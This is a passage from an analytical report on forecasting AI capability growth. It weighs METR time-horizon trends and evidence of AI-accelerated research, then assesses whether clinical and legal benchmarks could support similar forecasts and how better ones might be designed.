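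That trial was separate from the timing of benchmark tasks, but anyone hiring programmers to work for 30 hours without AI is likely to face the same reluctance. Those who accept may differ from the 2024 contractors in skill or in how often they still write code by hand. Expert estimates could also drift if experts asked in 2026 how long a job takes imagine a colleague with an AI agent. METR's newest human times would then be too short compared with the older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 3.6 months.

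### The case that growth will quicken

The strongest recent evidence of faster growth comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal test results, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the faster improvement, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

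The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The team measured progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than with time horizons. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, when time horizons were already doubling about every four months. If their growth rate had also doubled since then, the doubling time would now be about two months, but Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months.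 The index may behave differently from time horizons, or Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors. In either case, a forecaster who starts from 3.6 months should not halve it to account for the assessment, since that estimate already covers much of the same period.

Whether growth will speed up further depends on whether the effect feeds on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing in a personal capacity, reasons as follows:

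1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
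3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research is faster. Keeping up the new pace for months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the unaided amount.
4. Better models will speed up researchers further, which will produce better models sooner.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This is consistent with the third step, but self-reported productivity is weak evidence. The second step matters most. If experiments are more important than labour, doubling progress would require an even larger gain in labour, and further gains would help less.

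In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI research has sped up but finds the fourth step far from certain. A doubling of progress without any acceleration in compute rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour almost useless, but a shortage could still arise later. Some better methods may also work only in larger models, so finding them would require more training compute, however many ideas researchers have. Davidson still expects progress to become two to three times faster if AI fully automates the research, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that.

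Past data give little help in choosing between these possibilities. Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. They described the past almost equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. The table shows how quickly such curves separate, starting from 27 hours:

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
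|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

After one year, the horizon on the accelerating curve is only 1.4 times as long as on the steady one, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. After two years it is more than 13 times as long, at about 19 working years. By the time measurements could confirm the acceleration, a forecast based on steady growth would already be badly wrong.

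### The case that growth will slow or fail to carry over

Part of the recent speed-up may come from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that cannot continue indefinitely. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than they bought chips. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount at most a hundredfold without more hardware. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, and the doubling time might return towards seven months.

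Epoch AI's analysis offers some support for this explanation. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models attempt without external tools, and companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such setups. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for this benchmark, too few to detect a modest change. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months is also evidence that growth had not slowed by November 2026, unless the new tasks hid a slowdown.

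Models could also keep improving on METR's tasks without improving as much elsewhere. The November update included work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

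Results on ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the capabilities index. None of the models, including the two at the top of that index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Poor results at one date do not show that growth is slower. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks, and a model can improve quickly for a long time before an employer would accept its work. Naam compares the same models inside and outside the laboratory and estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, OpenAI's internal work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months at the latest doubling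 time of 3.6 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the lag would keep growing and the 3.6-month doubling time would not apply to internal work. The evidence for a widening gap so far is the four months of OpenAI data described earlier, and another year of the same measurements would be a much better test.

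## What clinical and legal benchmarks can support

No current benchmark of clinical diagnosis or legal research can support a time-horizon forecast, and neither field seems to have a published time horizon. The main obstacle is the lack of data on how long the tasks take people, rather than outdated answers. The best legal benchmark can support a short-term forecast of success rates on its own questions. Clinical benchmarks are less useful for forecasting because models have nearly solved the one with the clearest record of progress in diagnosis, and the harder ones are too new to show a trend.

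### Five requirements

Anyone who wants to extrapolate a time horizon needs a benchmark that meets five requirements:

1. Skilled people have completed the tasks against the clock, and the tasks range from minutes to many hours. Over a narrow range, the success-length slope β is hard to estimate.
2. Every task has a date, and its answer key is correct for that date.
3. Experts who grade the same answer usually agree. If they disagree about one answer in ten, differences between scores above 90% mean little.
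4. Several generations of AI have attempted the same tasks with the same tools and grading.
5. The best systems still fail often enough for further progress to show.

### What task length means in diagnosis

A diagnosis can take months but require very little work. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes with a patient who is always tired, 10 minutes reading blood results a week later, and 30 minutes on the case six weeks after that, following a biopsy. The doctor has done one hour of work over seven weeks. This counts as a one-hour task when measuring time horizons, because an AI system would have to wait just as long for the biopsy.

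*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of AI agents in healthcare, describes clinical timescales from instant surgical decisions to years of managing one patient. Those years consist mostly of short tasks, but the tasks are not fully separate because each decision depends on what happened after the last one.

Hard cases don't necessarily take long, either. A specialist may take a minute to recognise a rare disease that a generalist would never identify. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested an AI system on 72 patients from a US network for undiagnosed diseases. The system named the working diagnosis for 50 of them from the referral notes alone. Those notes may summarise years of investigation, but the system only had to read them and propose a diagnosis.

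The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) removes the wait for answers and test results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduces the benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The participant starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the case file supplies the replies, inventing a plausible result if the published case doesn't include the test. Physicians who reviewed 508 of these replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and none gave away the diagnosis.

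A doctor can therefore work through a months-long case in one sitting, which makes the working time measurable. But Nori and colleagues measured effort in money, charging $300 for each visit plus the price of every test, so an expensive scan that takes a minute to order counts as more effort than an hour of thought.

Timing doctors on such cases would also be expensive because they usually fail. METR averages only successful attempts, and the physicians who took SDBench got 20% of cases right, despite a median of 12 years' experience. If five physicians each had a 20% chance of solving a case, there would be a 33% chance that none of them solved it, which would leave the case without a measured time. An average of three successful timings per case would require 15 attempts per case, or 4,560 for the whole benchmark. Specialists would succeed more often, but their times might be much shorter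 than those of generalists who had to work the answer out.

Even with good timings, a diagnostic time horizon would have limited room to grow, because few diagnoses are likely to take a doctor more than several hours. A one-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would reach about 11 hours in two years, leaving hardly any longer diagnoses to test.

### The strongest clinical benchmarks

Two newer benchmarks are harder for AI than SDBench. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on work inside patients' electronic records. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional tests single responses to clinicians' questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives its results.

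| Benchmark | Tasks | Physicians' score | Best AI score | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBench | 304 diagnostic cases | 20% correct | 85.5% correct (2025) | Cost of visits and tests |
| PhysicianBench | 100 tasks in patient records, some of them diagnostic | – | 46.3% completed (May 2026) | Tool calls, 27 per task on average |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 conversations with clinicians | 43.7 points | 59.0 points (2026) | None, as physicians had unlimited time |

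On SDBench, a test of medical diagnosis, GPT-4o got 49.3% of cases right, and o3, released 11 months later, got 78.6%. The log-odds of success rose by 1.3, or about 1.5 a year, which is midway between the older pace on METR's software tasks (1.0 a year) and the latest (2.0 a year). Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and o3 may have seen more of the published cases in training than GPT-4o did.

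The answer key should go out of date slowly, since a final diagnosis from 2018 normally stays correct. Grading is also reliable, as the automatic grader disagreed with physicians on only five of 112 diagnoses. But scores have little room to rise, because Microsoft's own system, which uses o3 to simulate a panel of five doctors, already solved about six in seven cases in 2025. The cases are also teaching puzzles, so success on them may be weak evidence of how well a system would diagnose ordinary patients.

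OpenAI's original HealthBench has results from more generations of models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it consists of 5,000 medical scenarios, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors. Scores published by OpenAI rise from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 41.8% for o1, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for the thinking version of GPT-5. These scores are shares of the available points, not of tasks completed. A model that earned 67% of the points on every scenario might not give a single complete answer, so the scores cannot be used in a success curve.

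It is also unclear what score on HealthBench Professional would count as doing the job. Its physicians earned less than half the points even with unlimited time and internet access. The rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer, may reward details that busy doctors leave out. About a third of the conversations come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, so the AI scores may be lower than they would be on typical questions.

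PhysicianBench would be the best starting point for a clinical time horizon. Liu and colleagues adapted its tasks from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist to review a patient's record and recommend what to do. The information is already in the record, so researchers could time a specialist from opening it to finishing the note. A task counts as completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, such as ordering the right drug at the right dose. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on average and 28% in all three of its attempts, so later models have plenty of room to improve.

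PhysicianBench lacks a record over time. The 12 models in the study all date from the first months of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 (29.3% against 31.7%). *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, keeps the rule that an agent must pass every checkpoint, so later results could extend the record if the agents' tools also stay the same. The answer key may also have a weakness, because the researchers shifted the dates in patients' records to protect privacy, which makes it harder to tell which year's guidelines an answer should follow.

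Other benchmarks of medical agents are less suitable. MedAgentBench has 300 tasks, but most are single steps, such as looking up one laboratory value. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) covers scans, pathology slides and patient records. Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 in all nine categories. However, Opus 5.5's success rate ranged from 20% to 100% across them, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The paper gives completion times for the AI agents but not for doctors.

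### What task length means in legal research

Legal research is easier to time than clinical work because a lawyer can write a research memo without waiting for test results. The work can take from five minutes, for looking up a filing deadline, to weeks, for sorting through conflicting judgments. However, some long assignments, such as checking one rule in all 50 US states, count as many short tasks under METR's definition.

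The time a legal memo takes depends on how thorough it has to be, because a lawyer can always check one more case. *VLAIR*, a study by the AI testing company Vals AI, is one of the few that recorded lawyers' times. Lawyers at a US firm answered 200 research questions without generative AI and reported how long each one took. *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*, a Mondaq article about the study, gives their baseline time as 25 minutes.

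The lawyers scored 69% on average, against 74% to 78% for four AI products. Vals AI believes the lawyers lost marks because their short answers left out parts of the reference answer. A complete memo might have taken much longer than 25 minutes. A legal time horizon must therefore be based on how long lawyers take to write memos that meet the same standard as the AI system's.

### The strongest legal benchmarks

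*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) collected public results on legal tasks from 2023 to 2026. The benchmarks used different tasks and scoring rules, so their scores do not form a single trend. Two are more demanding than *VLAIR*. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could search the web and a database of court decisions. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, agents receive a client's documents and must produce finished legal work.

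| Benchmark | Tasks | Lawyers' score | Best AI score | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | 413 research questions | None | 55.8% fully correct (November 2026) | Not measured |
| VLAIR | 200 research questions | 69% of marks | 78% of marks (July 2025) | Reported by the lawyers |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 1,251 public tasks and 120 private ones | None | 27.1% fully correct (November 2026) | Rough estimates only |

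Legal Research Bench comes closest to meeting the requirements. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, which took about four hours each to prepare. Where the law may change, the question states the date as of which the agent has to answer. Fixing the date seems to work, since models were fully correct on 28.7% of questions that depend on whether a rule is still good law, close to their overall average of 27.2%.

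*VLAIR* shows how reference answers can become outdated when questions have no fixed dates. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was three as of March 2025, but it noted that Colorado's law would end on 1 July. When the researchers collected the AI answers that July, the count was already wrong, and ChatGPT correctly found that only two of the three laws were still in force.

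An answer on Legal Research Bench counts as correct only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, about nine on average, and its citations check out. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks but got 42.9% of questions fully right. Lawyers who graded the same answers agreed on 83.4% of individual criteria and 87.9% of overall verdicts. GPT-5.4, which grades the benchmark, matched the majority of lawyers about as often. Scores approaching 88% will be hard to interpret because the remaining failures may reflect disagreements between graders.

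No lawyers have taken the benchmark, so it has no human completion times. The only evidence that task length might predict success is indirect. Models were fully correct on 41.8% of questions with six or fewer rubric criteria but on only 15.2% of those with 13 or more, a fall of 1.4 in log-odds. If questions with more criteria also take longer to research, success could fall with task length as steeply as it does in software, rather than staying nearly flat as Mertens and colleagues found for short legal tasks. But extra criteria make a fully correct answer less likely even when the research takes no longer, so only timing people on the questions can show whether length matters.

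The growth record for legal research is short but useful. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists 91 models tested on a private set of 208 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 38.5%, and Gemini 4 Carbon led in early November with 55.8%. Between those two scores, the log-odds of success rose by 0.70 in about nine months, or roughly 0.9 a year. That is close to the pace in software when time horizons there doubled every seven months, and about half the latest software pace.

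With so few questions, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere between 0.4 and 1.5 a year. The top score out of 91 is probably also partly due to luck. Newer models don't always score higher. Opus 5.5 scored 50.5%, below Opus 5 at 55.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.5.

If the log-odds kept rising by 0.9 a year, the best model would get about 76% of the questions fully right in November 2027, with a range of about 65% to 85% from sampling error. In a little under two years, it would reach 88%, the level at which lawyers' own verdicts diverge. So the benchmark could support a forecast about a year ahead, but only for success on questions like these.

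Score gains from better search tools could also be mistaken for progress in AI. Opus 4.8 got 42.9% of questions fully right with tools and 8.7% without them. The benchmark asks about the law as of a fixed date but lets agents search the web, where new commentary on an old question may appear.

Scores on the Legal Agent Benchmark are not comparable over time, although they seem to show much faster progress. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported in May that the best model fully completed 7.1% of private tasks. In November, the best score in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) was 27.1%. In between, Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no system could satisfy, which had made up to 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) impossible to complete. Vals AI had also improved the software that runs the agents. None of the models that Harvey named in May appears on the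 new leaderboard, so none of them can be used to compare the two sets of results.

The strict scoring rule also makes progress uneven. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. If failures were independent, these figures would imply about 35 criteria per task. Meeting 99% of the criteria would then raise task completion to about 70%. Scores could therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise suddenly, even if the models improve only gradually.

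Human times for these tasks are rough guesses. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which presents an AI system for legal work, sorts the public tasks by complexity into groups of 3, 10 and 20 hours. It notes that no lawyers have done them under controlled conditions. Three estimated lengths are too few to fit a reliable curve. *VLAIR* has a separate reported time for each question, so Vals AI could already use those times for a rough first estimate of the slope in legal research.

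### Designing an adequate benchmark for each field

Each field needs a fixed set of tasks to track AI progress and a new set every year to measure drift. If the same models do worse on the new tasks than on old ones that take people equally long, current work has become harder for AI. Researchers testing one model would need about 770 tasks in each set to measure a difference of five percentage points with a 95% margin of error of at most five points. Testing 13 models on every task would reduce this to about 340, if the models' results are as correlated as they are on Legal Research Bench.

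For diagnosis, researchers could combine interactive cases like SDBench's with record reviews like PhysicianBench's, all fixed to one date, such as 1 January 2027. Participants would see only the guidelines and journals available on that date, not the open web. Relevant specialists would work without AI, and only their working time would count. The cases should range from a two-minute reading of a test result to a full day's review of a complicated history, with at least three successful timings for each. Later biopsies, genetic tests or follow-up would confirm the diagnoses, and researchers would drop any unconfirmed case on which three specialists disagreed. Hospitals would supply new cases each year, because the journal series behind SDBench provides fewer than 40 a year. To check for memorisation, researchers could compare cases from before and after each model's training cut-off, as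 *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) did with published cases.

For legal research, the frozen set could have 200 questions, 25 at each of eight lengths from 15 minutes to 32 hours. Each question would state when the events happened and the date as of which to answer. Lawyers and AI systems would search the same archive of statutes and judgments as it stood on that date, including a record of which precedents courts had overruled. For each question, two lawyers would each write a memo without AI, and only the times of memos that met every criterion would count. Other lawyers would grade the memos without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They could also compare memos in pairs, as experts did in *JudgmentBench* (2026), to check that the rubrics give higher scores to the work lawyers prefer. The yearly set would use recent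 questions from law firms, timed and graded in the same way. The timed work for the frozen set alone would take about 3,200 hours and cost $1.1 million at the $349 an hour that *Parthenon Law* assumes, or more if many memos failed.
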